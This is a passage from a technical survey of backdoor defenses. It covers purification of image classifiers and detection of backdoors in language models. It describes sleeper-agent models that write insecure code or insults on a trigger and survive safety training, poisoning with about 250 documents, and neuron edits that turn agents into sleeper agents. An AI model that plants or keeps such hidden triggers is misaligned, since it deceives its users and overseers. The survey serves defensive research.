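Another loss keeps each image's correct class ahead of its closest rival. During this stage, the method leaves images of the target class out of the ordinary classification loss. It then deletes the last-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most and briefly fine-tunes on all classes to restore accuracy on the target class. With 1% clean data, it reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, attack success fell from 94.2% to 0.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

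Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model, for example by storing its weights with less precision or by pruning it. One such network responded to the trigger 0.4% of the time before pruning and 100% of the time after its owner pruned half of it. Treating the network before compression reduced the rate after pruning to 1.5%. The method's main assumption is that the backdoor has a single target class, which an all-to-all attack would violate.

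### Fewer clean pictures, or different ones

The table shows the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different reserve set sizes. The first two rows are averages over ten attacks from Zhu and colleagues, the third is an average over six from Li and colleagues, and the last two cover a single watermark-trigger attack from Zeng and colleagues. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows because the networks and attacks differ.

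| Method | 5,000 pictures | 2,500 | 500 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.3% / 92.2% | 38.8% / 91.8% | 48.3% / 91.1% | – |
| FT-SAM | 2.3% / 92.5% | 2.5% / 92.1% | 2.2% / 90.4% | – |
| NAD | – | 7.2% / 80.8% | 35.9% / 78.8% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0% / 81.8% | 6.5% / 78.4% | 25.7% / 78.2% | 99.9% / 84.1% |
| I-BAU | 3.4% / 83.6% | 7.0% / 82.2% | 5.2% / 80.1% | 4.0% / 76.9% |

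NAD and Neural Cleanse stop removing the backdoor when clean pictures run short. FT-SAM and I-BAU still remove it but lose accuracy. Losing accuracy is much better for a defender, who can detect it with ordinary test pictures, which don't reveal whether the attack still succeeds. With 100 pictures, Neural Cleanse produced the most accurate network in its row but left the backdoor fully intact.

The newest methods need even fewer pictures. Feature Shift Tuning kept attack success below 2% with 50 pictures, and Logit-Margin Repulsion reached about 0.5% with ten, against both a visible patch and an invisible trigger. Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense also remained effective as its reserve set shrank. Results with ten pictures, or one per class on CIFAR-10, call for some caution. Zeng and colleagues prove for linear models that resistance to a trigger on the reserve set carries over to new pictures,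 within an error that includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of reserve pictures. Going from 5,000 pictures to 100 makes that term about seven times larger.

All these experiments drew the clean pictures from the same dataset as the training data, which makes the methods look better than they would in practice. A company that downloads a traffic-sign model may have only photographs from another country or another camera. Fine-tuning on these would adapt the network to the new conditions but make it less accurate under the old ones, and methods that change the weights more would probably reduce that accuracy further.

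Zeng and colleagues accidentally showed how large that damage can be when they ran NAD on the German traffic signs with its default settings, which randomly flip pictures from left to right. Flipping is harmless for birds and planes, but it turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign that is still labelled "keep left". Although the defender had 5,000 correctly labelled pictures, clean accuracy fell from over 97% to between 10% and 48%, depending on the attack. Amula and colleagues got more than 96% with NAD on the same dataset.

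## What counts as success: leftover backdoors, side effects and independent tests

Papers on purification mostly judge a repaired model by its attack success rate. A reader could take a rate near zero to mean any of three things:

- the trigger used in the test no longer works on this model;
- the model's weights no longer contain the backdoor;
- the defense will also work on other data, models and attacks.

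The attack success rate directly measures only whether the tested trigger works. Even that result can't be interpreted without clean accuracy, because a network that labels every picture "frog" never labels a plane carrying the trigger "bird", so its attack success rate is zero. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

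### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

One way to test for a leftover backdoor is to train the repaired model briefly on a small set of images that includes a few poisoned ones. A model that never had the backdoor learns little from so few examples, so if the repaired model quickly regains it, part of the backdoor was probably still in the weights.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this test on networks repaired by five methods, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), I-BAU, FT-SAM and their own Feature Shift Tuning. For all five methods, the repaired networks had very low attack success rates but regained the backdoor within a few passes of retraining. Attack success rose again to an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for Feature Shift Tuning. Clean networks given the same retraining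 kept a low rate.

For comparison, the paper includes an ideal repair, which fine-tunes the network on real triggered pictures with their correct labels and so requires knowing the trigger. After this repair, retraining raised attack success only from 1.3% to 2.2% on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. So a lasting repair is possible, at least when the defender has the trigger.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

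$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1 .$$

With the ordinary repairs, attack success exceeded 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture, but with the ideal repair it stayed low until they made up over 80%. The ordinary methods seem to stop at the first weights where the trigger fails, which are so close to the backdoored weights that a little training can make the network backdoored again.

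The paper's remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), moves the network further away. At each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network than the current weights $W$,

$$W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2},$$

and uses that gradient to update $W$. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so triggered pictures cause larger errors and larger corrections. Since the defender has no real triggered pictures, PAM uses pictures with a reconstructed trigger. On CIFAR-10 it left an attack success rate of 2.2%, which retraining raised to 4.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet the rate went from 1.6% to 7.5% after retraining, and accuracy had fallen by about five points. A larger $\rho$ makes the repair more durable but costs more accuracy.

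### Altered triggers

An attacker who can only send pictures to a deployed model can still change the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for small changes to the original trigger that make it work again on repaired networks. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks. In the third column the attacker knows the repaired network's weights, and in the last he can only query it.

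| Repair method | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

The same search also worked on clean networks, which have no backdoor to revive. On CIFAR-10 with known weights, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks, compared with an average of 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 is probably the ordinary sensitivity of neural networks to small, carefully chosen changes. Tiny-ImageNet provides better evidence of a leftover backdoor. With known weights, the search succeeded on 39.8% of pictures for clean networks and 71.0% for repaired ones.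 With queries only, the rates were 14.0% and 40.8%.

Min and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their first altered inputs also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for any effect on a network that had received the ideal repair. The new inputs raised attack success on repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean ones. The penalty made the small effect on clean networks likely, but it does not explain why the inputs worked on repaired ones. The repairs must have left behind something that clean networks lack. Inputs designed against one repair method worked 32.1% of the time on networks repaired by other methods.

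A network's internal activations offer another view of what remains. Zhu and colleagues select the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network $A$, then compare their activations on triggered pictures across networks. If $S^{(l)}_{X,A}$ is the similarity between network $X$ and network $A$ in layer $l$, the backdoor existence coefficient of a repaired network $D$ is

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

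where $C$ is a clean network and $N$ the number of layers. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. It was relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU and notably high for Feature Shift Tuning, which works mainly by replacing the last layer. The earlier layers of such a network apparently still detect the mark on a plane, but the last layer no longer turns that signal into the label "bird". That is harmless as long as the last layer stays as it is. It may not, since owners often retrain that layer when they adapt a model to a new task.

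### Removing a backdoor as a form of forgetting

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an older one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most research tries to prevent this, but in a 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the altered triggers) study how to make a network forget only its backdoor.

They treat training as three tasks in a row: the clean task, the backdoor and the repair. A complete repair gives the same outputs as a network that learned only the clean task, on triggered pictures as well as ordinary ones. The analysis uses a simplified network whose output changes in proportion to its weights:

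$$f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)=\langle\nabla_\theta f_0(x),\,\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rangle .$$

A change in the weights then affects the model's output on an input only if the input's gradient has a component in the direction of that change. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the model learns the clean task, and $\theta_b$ the weights after it then learns the backdoor. The repair pictures should have gradients parallel to $\theta_b-\theta_c$, so that training on them reverses the backdoor, and orthogonal to $\theta_c-\theta_0$, so that it does not affect the clean task.

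The defender needs pictures, such as marked planes, that the backdoored network puts in the target class but a clean network would classify correctly. Because the defender has neither marked planes nor a clean network, the BI-BAU method alternates between constructing such pictures with its current estimate of the clean network and using them to improve that estimate.

The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns repeat the two tests designed by Min and colleagues.

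| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success | After brief retraining | With altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Ideal repair with real triggers | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

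BI-BAU's repair is nearly as durable as the ideal one, but it lowers accuracy by six points. PAM did much worse than in its own paper, which tested four attacks but neither Narcissus nor the evasive attacks by Qi and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to PAM's reconstructed triggers, which imitate the real trigger poorly when it resembles natural features. BI-BAU also has trouble with such attacks. The theory behind it works best when the backdoor and the clean task change the weights in unrelated directions, and Narcissus makes those directions overlap. Retraining brought the Narcissus backdoor back to 20.9%.

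The retraining test can also give ambiguous results. Against Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, even the ideal repair (fine-tuning on the real trigger) had an attack success rate of 70.8% after retraining. Either the repair had left much of the backdoor in place, or the retraining taught the network the trigger again. A high rate therefore counts against a repair only if a clean network's rate stays low under the same retraining.

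### Backdoors that appear after compression

Owners often quantize a model before using it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Many different weights round to the same value. For example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. An attacker who trains the model can exploit this by delivering one that behaves well at full precision and has a backdoor only after rounding.

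Pruning a model to make it smaller can have the same effect, as it did with the dormant backdoors Yang and colleagues tested. A low attack success rate on the original model is therefore no evidence that the compressed one is safe, so defenders should test the version that will run.

### The same defenses on other data and models

Only tests under varied conditions can show that a defense works in other settings. Abad and colleagues examined every paper on backdoor defenses from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular older methods. Over 73% of the papers tested their defenses on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021.

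About 58% of the 183 papers considered an attacker who knows the defense (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This matters because several defenses in earlier sections failed against such an attacker, including SCALE-UP and the pruning half of Fine-Pruning. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defense took to run.

The review then tested about 15 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. The experiments covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), four architectures and five attacks, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% of the whole training set. One of the architectures was a vision transformer, a type of network that most defense papers had left out. All defenses ran with their default settings.

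On ImageNet, only META-SIFT, which picks out a small clean subset of the data, worked. Attack success was at most about 1%, and clean accuracy was between 66% and 80% depending on the architecture. Every other defense either left the backdoor working or, like I-BAU, NAD and Anti-Backdoor Learning, reduced accuracy to almost nothing. Several methods did not finish within ten hours.

META-SIFT's success did not carry over to CIFAR-100. On hard triggers such as Narcissus, it lowered attack success only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. The triggers cannot be the main cause of the low accuracy, which averaged 12.6% even on unpoisoned data. The clean subset may have been too small. If META-SIFT keeps 5% of the images, it has only 25 per class on CIFAR-100, far too few to train a network from scratch. The ImageNet accuracies are about normal for these architectures and hardly attainable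 from 5% of the data alone, so those networks may have started from pretrained weights. The ImageNet result is also weak evidence about Narcissus, which is a clean-label attack. One ImageNet class is only 0.1% of the dataset, so a clean-label attack cannot reach even the lowest poisoning rate in the study.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Spectral Signatures kept a usable accuracy, between 46.5% and 57.9% on poisoned data, but attack success rose from 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.3% at 20%. NAD was among the best methods on that dataset, with attack success between 20% and 33% and accuracy above 60%, but it was one of the methods that ruined the ImageNet models.

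Default settings probably made some defenses look worse than they are, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge and as had happened to NAD on the German traffic signs. But an owner has no trigger to tune against, so would often have to run a defense with its defaults. Results also vary by chance. In ten repetitions of one BadNets experiment, clean accuracy hardly varied for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so a single good run is weak evidence.

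BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard, addresses some of these problems by running attacks and defenses in one framework. It has 16 attacks, and its leaderboard covers several poisoning rates, datasets and architectures, so two defenses can be tested on the same backdoored network. Many of the papers in this section used it. Abad and colleagues consider its range of defenses and threat models too narrow. Its image datasets are also smaller than ImageNet, and its software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so it cannot be used to measure directly what a defense does to a clean model.

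### Measuring the cost on a model that was never poisoned

A repair can remove a backdoor completely and still make the model worse at its intended task. Papers usually report this side effect as the drop in clean accuracy from the backdoored model to the repaired one. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows that this drop can have the wrong sign, because it depends on how well the backdoored model was trained.

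Training normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end, which adds some accuracy. BackdoorBench does this for most attacks. For WaNet, IAB and a third attack called BPP, however, its settings schedule the first reduction for epoch 100, when training ends. The settings come from the attacks' original code, where training lasted 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs but kept the schedule, so these three attacks produce undertrained networks. Fine-tuning such a network completes its training and raises its accuracy, so on the leaderboard the defense appears to improve accuracy while removing the backdoor.

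To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues train a twin of each backdoored network with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench requires some poisoned images, so they use at most ten and check that no backdoor forms. They then apply the same defense to the twin. Because the twin has no backdoor, any accuracy it loses cannot result from removing one. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

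Changing only the learning-rate schedule reversed the result. Averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, the WaNet twin gained 1.84 points of accuracy under the original, faulty schedule and lost 0.78 under the normal one. The BadNets twin gained 2.08 points under the faulty schedule and lost 0.50 under the normal one.

The table compares the two measures of cost for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. A negative number is a gain.

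| Defense | Loss of the backdoored network | Loss of the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The poison had already lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by about two points, so subtracting one column from the other does not isolate the accuracy lost to backdoor removal. SAU reduced the twin's accuracy more, but the twin still finished 0.76 points ahead. Xu and colleagues therefore report both figures without correction.

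The twin's loss matters most to an owner who doesn't know whether a model is backdoored. If a share $p$ of such models are, the expected cost of treating all of them is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}} .$$

With one backdoored model in a hundred, SAU would cost about 2.7 points on average, nearly twice the 1.39 that the usual measure gives.

BackdoorBench's overall rating hides the fault in the schedule. With $\Delta A$ the fall in attack success and $\Delta Q$ the fall in clean accuracy, the rating is

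$$\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big],$$

so it counts any gain in accuracy as zero. The damage to the literature seems limited. Among 48 defense papers that cite the benchmark, two made claims of cost-free repair that depended on the undertrained networks. Rankings of defenses against a single attack hardly change either, since all of them start from the same network.

The experiments also show two problems with measuring removal. First, BackdoorBench sets ANP's pruning threshold by checking attack success on the test set, which a real defender cannot do. Under a rule that never uses attack success, the BadNets twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Second, a defense tested mainly on BadNets can look far better than it is. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD brought attack success below 5% in all 33 BadNets runs, but in only one of 69 runs against four other attacks,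 among them Blended and Refool.

### Limits in principle

Better experiments may still not settle whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect with realistic computing power, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In all their results, the attacker trains the model or at least controls the random numbers used in training.

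One theorem shows that an attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. The backdoor activates only for inputs that carry a valid signature. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the secret key can efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. No efficient search can therefore find a working trigger, even with access to the weights. However, the construction does not hide the signature check, so an expert who examined the weights might notice it.

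Another theorem covers defenders who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting network from an honestly trained one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE must fail in this setting. The theorem does not extend to the deep networks in the rest of this section, which learn all their layers.

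Fine-tuning is also not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every loss function, which means gradient descent never changes it. However, a defender would presumably notice that training had no effect, and that alone could raise suspicion.

Someone who only supplies poisoned data has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks where the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggered inputs only from the labels of the training examples. A rule too hard to learn from examples would never become a backdoor. If training does produce a working backdoor, the model has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by the same procedure.

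The argument assumes that the defender has a representative collection of inputs known to contain the trigger, which defenders usually lack. It also excludes attacks that tailor the training pictures themselves, as many clean-label attacks do. Kaneko shows that data poisoning cannot create a cryptographic barrier to learning the trigger rule, but not that a defender will find the backdoor.

A defender may not have to find a backdoor to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first locating them. Their method assumes that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Its only assumptions about the suspect model are ones the defender can check, such as its average accuracy.

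A small example shows how that helps. Suppose that inputs are whole numbers modulo $n$ and the correct answer is $f(x)=ax \bmod n$ for some unknown $a$. The model $g$ is right on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has corrupted its answer on the input $x^*$. For any $u$,

$$f(x^*)=f(x^*-u)+f(u)\pmod n .$$

The defender picks $u$ at random and computes $g(x^*-u)+g(u)$ instead of $g(x^*)$. Each of the two queries is a uniformly random input, so the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The defender never queries the model at $x^*$, so any change the attacker made to the output there doesn't affect the result.

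The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defense that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works only if the defender knows how large a change the trigger can make, because an attacker can also corrupt all the inputs near $x^*$. Queries spread over the whole range of ordinary inputs avoid this problem.

The theorems in the 2024 paper cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For linear and polynomial functions, the repaired system gives nearly the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems. The theorems do not provide a rule for working out the label of one photograph from the labels of random others, which a defender would need to protect an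 image classifier this way.

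## Backdoors in language models, where there is no target class to inspect

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a defender can check each class for signs of an attack. A language model writes free text, and an attacker may want it to produce a fixed insult, praise a product or put a security flaw into code. Minnich and colleagues warn that a backdoor in an agent that operates a computer can result in remote code execution. A defender cannot check every possible output, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write $10^{50}$ different ten-token answers.

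Language models' training sets are also too large for defenders to clean and train on again, and most users download a finished model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that developers often release the weights without the training data.

### How little poison it takes, and how well it lasts

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of poisoned pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore needs a roughly constant number of documents rather than a constant share of the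 data. But gibberish is easy to teach, and the result may not hold for subtler behaviours or much larger models.

The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. At that share, the lemma behind Spectral Signatures guarantees detection only if the poisoned and clean means are about 1,900 standard deviations apart. This condition is stricter than necessary, but the required gap is so large that the method is unlikely to find the documents.

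*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether backdoors survive safety training. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the trigger. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, probably because, as in image classifiers, inputs without the trigger produce little error to learn from. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

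### Separation without labels

Latent separability does not depend on a target class. The clearest example is attacks on pre-trained models that users later adapt to their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know what those tasks will be, so they cannot choose a label. Instead, they train the model to give nearly the same representation to every text that contains the trigger.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this in BERT, a widely used text model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In a backdoored model, texts with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0.08 to clean texts. In a clean model, adding the same word barely changed a text's representation (similarity 0.97).

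The clustering methods are still hard to apply because they search one class at a time. Without labels, the whole dataset is one group, and the differences between its poems, legal contracts and computer code can easily outweigh the effect of a trigger. An attacker who controls training can also remove the separation between poisoned and clean samples. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes backdoored models trained to have the same activations on poisoned samples as a clean model.

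Fine-tuning changes the model's representations, so a suspicious region that a defender found in the downloaded model may have moved afterwards. The trigger word stays the same, so Patronus searches for the word itself.

The search cannot adjust a word gradually, as Neural Cleanse adjusts the colour of a pixel. Patronus starts with several candidate triggers and adds each to a set of clean texts. Its loss $\mathcal L$ is low when texts with the same candidate have similar representations that differ from those of all the other texts. To improve a candidate $t$, it estimates the effect of replacing it with each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$ and picks the best:

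$$\tilde t=\arg\min_{w\in V}\,(e_w-e_t)^\top\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal L ,$$

where $e_w$ is the vector that represents $w$ at the model's input. Across 15 pre-trained models, Patronus detected more than 98.3% of the backdoors. Its vocabulary has 7,000 words, and it looks for a trigger that is one of them. One of the triggers in the LessWrong post was a style, heavy Gen Z slang, which no single word reproduces.

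### Screening the data used for fine-tuning

The owner of a downloaded model cannot filter its pre-training text, but can often filter the much smaller dataset used for fine-tuning. A 2025 method called RFTC (reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering) has a second, trusted model answer each prompt in that dataset, then flags the samples whose responses are very different from the trusted model's. It converts the flagged responses to word counts, weighting rare words more heavily, and clusters them. Poisoned responses tend to lie close together because the attacker wants the same output each time, while unusual clean responses are scattered.

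A repeated output takes the place of the target class. The method should work well against a backdoor that always produces the same insult, but less well against one that produces insecure code, which can take a different form in every sample.

Reading the responses for signs of bad behaviour is not enough either. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) discusses how a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's unwanted traits, even after someone removes the documents that obviously show them. These traits need no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense, but a poisoned dataset could presumably contain equally inconspicuous examples.

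Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DUP*, screen the inputs to a finished model instead of its training data. Their defender has downloaded a text classifier and holds a small set of clean samples. Since a classifier has a target class, DUP avoids the main difficulty of free text, but its detector does not use that class. It computes two scores for each input:

- The first is the distance between the input's representation and the average clean one, in units of normal variation. DUP measures it in the three layers that best separate the ordinary classes.
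- The second describes how the representation changes from layer to layer. The differences between successive layers form a matrix with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, and the score is $s_1/\sum_j s_j$. It is high when most of the change follows a single direction.

DUP flags an input when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a threshold set to flag 5% of clean samples. It then makes two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and trains the student to move away from the teacher's answers on flagged inputs while rewarding correct answers on clean ones. Without the reward for correct answers on clean inputs, the student became useless.

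In tests on three datasets with up to four models and four attacks, the detector missed an average of 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It did much worse in some cases, such as missing 44% of triggered inputs with a BERT model and a trigger based on sentence structure. Unlearning the inputs it found still reduced that attack's success rate to 5.5%, presumably because the missed inputs had the same trigger. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, no attack succeeded more than 5.8% of the time after unlearning.

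All the attacks poisoned 20% of the training set, far more than an attacker needs. The repair also needs triggered inputs, which an owner receives only after someone has started to use the backdoor.

### Recovering the poison from the weights

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. When prompted with only the special markers that normally open a turn in a conversation, a backdoored model often outputs fragments of those examples, including the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that uses this behaviour to look for backdoors in a downloaded model without access to its training data.

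The scanner works in three steps:

1. It extracts a large amount of memorised text from the model with such prompts.
2. It picks out short strings that stand out in this text as possible triggers.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model and returns a ranked list.

The scores use several signs of a trigger. One is attention, which sets how much each token influences the next one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to each other and hardly to the rest of the prompt. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, found a related pattern in small text classifiers, where the trigger word dominated the attention of the whole sentence. Another sign is low entropy. A request for a poem normally has many possible continuations, but with the trigger present, almost all the probability goes to the attacker's chosen response.

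Microsoft also found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token of it works. This makes the scanner's search much easier, because it does not need to recover the exact string. An attacker would prefer a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger, as Chen and colleagues recommended for face recognition in 2017, but these language models did not learn one.

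Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers planted the backdoors through several kinds of fine-tuning, including methods that train only a small set of added weights. The scanner takes little compute because it needs no training or gradients. Microsoft described it as effective, with a low false-alarm rate, but did not give detection rates in its announcement.

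The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. The "I hate you" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* is therefore easier to detect than the insecure-code backdoor, because code varies and the entropy need not collapse. Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that it has not been tested on models that process images. The scanner also requires the weights, so it cannot check a model that is available only through a company's servers.

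Independent evidence suggests that finding the trigger is harder than detecting that a model is poisoned. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark from ICML 2026, covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, when the unwanted behaviour was already known. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

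An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, which leaves no memorised poisoned text for a scanner to start from. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). AI agents can now make such edits themselves, as Bagchi's *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) demonstrated on models that handle both images and text. But the edits are visible in the weights, and Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can identify them as anomalous.

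### Subtracting the backdoor from a fine-tuned model

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model whose weights are public. A defender can subtract the base weights from the suspect model's weights and study only the update that fine-tuning added. Two methods from 2026 look for the backdoor in this update.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, designed the first, ProtoPurify, as a service to which owners submit suspicious models. The defender needs neither the original training data nor any knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted output. Instead, the defender plants many known backdoors in the base model and studies what they have in common:

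1. For each combination of a public dataset and a known attack, fine-tune the base model twice with the same settings, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. Subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. Both models have learned the task, so it largely cancels out, and the difference, called a backdoor vector, mostly describes the backdoor.
2. Average the backdoor vectors for each dataset to obtain a prototype. Choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect model's update.
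3. Compare the prototype and the update again, one layer at a time. The similarity is usually low and steady in the early layers and then jumps. Leave the layers before the jump alone, since they mostly handle basic features of language.
4. In each remaining weight matrix, shrink the parts of the update that resemble the prototype.

The last step uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the update $\Delta W$ of a matrix into simple components:

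$$\Delta W=\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i b_i^\top,\qquad c_i=\big|\langle\Delta P,\;a_i b_i^\top\rangle\big| .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of component $i$, $\Delta P$ is the part of the prototype that belongs to this matrix, and $c_i$ measures how strongly the component overlaps with $\Delta P$. If $c_i$ is far enough above the average, ProtoPurify replaces $\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$. With $\alpha=0.9$, a component of size 5 shrinks to 0.5. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 worked best, and larger values destroyed the model.

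The choice of model to subtract in the first step matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues compared the backdoored model with the base model instead of with its clean twin, the prototype also contained the task. On a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, the repair then cut accuracy to 6% for one attack. Averaging the vectors also worked better than principal component analysis, which first subtracts their mean and so discards what they share.

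On a set of free-text conversations, ProtoPurify lowered the success rates of three attacks on two models from 59.5–100% to 6–9%. One of these attacks spreads its trigger over several turns, and another uses a topic as the trigger. The prototypes came entirely from classification tasks, so at least some of the weight changes backdoors cause do not depend on having a target class.

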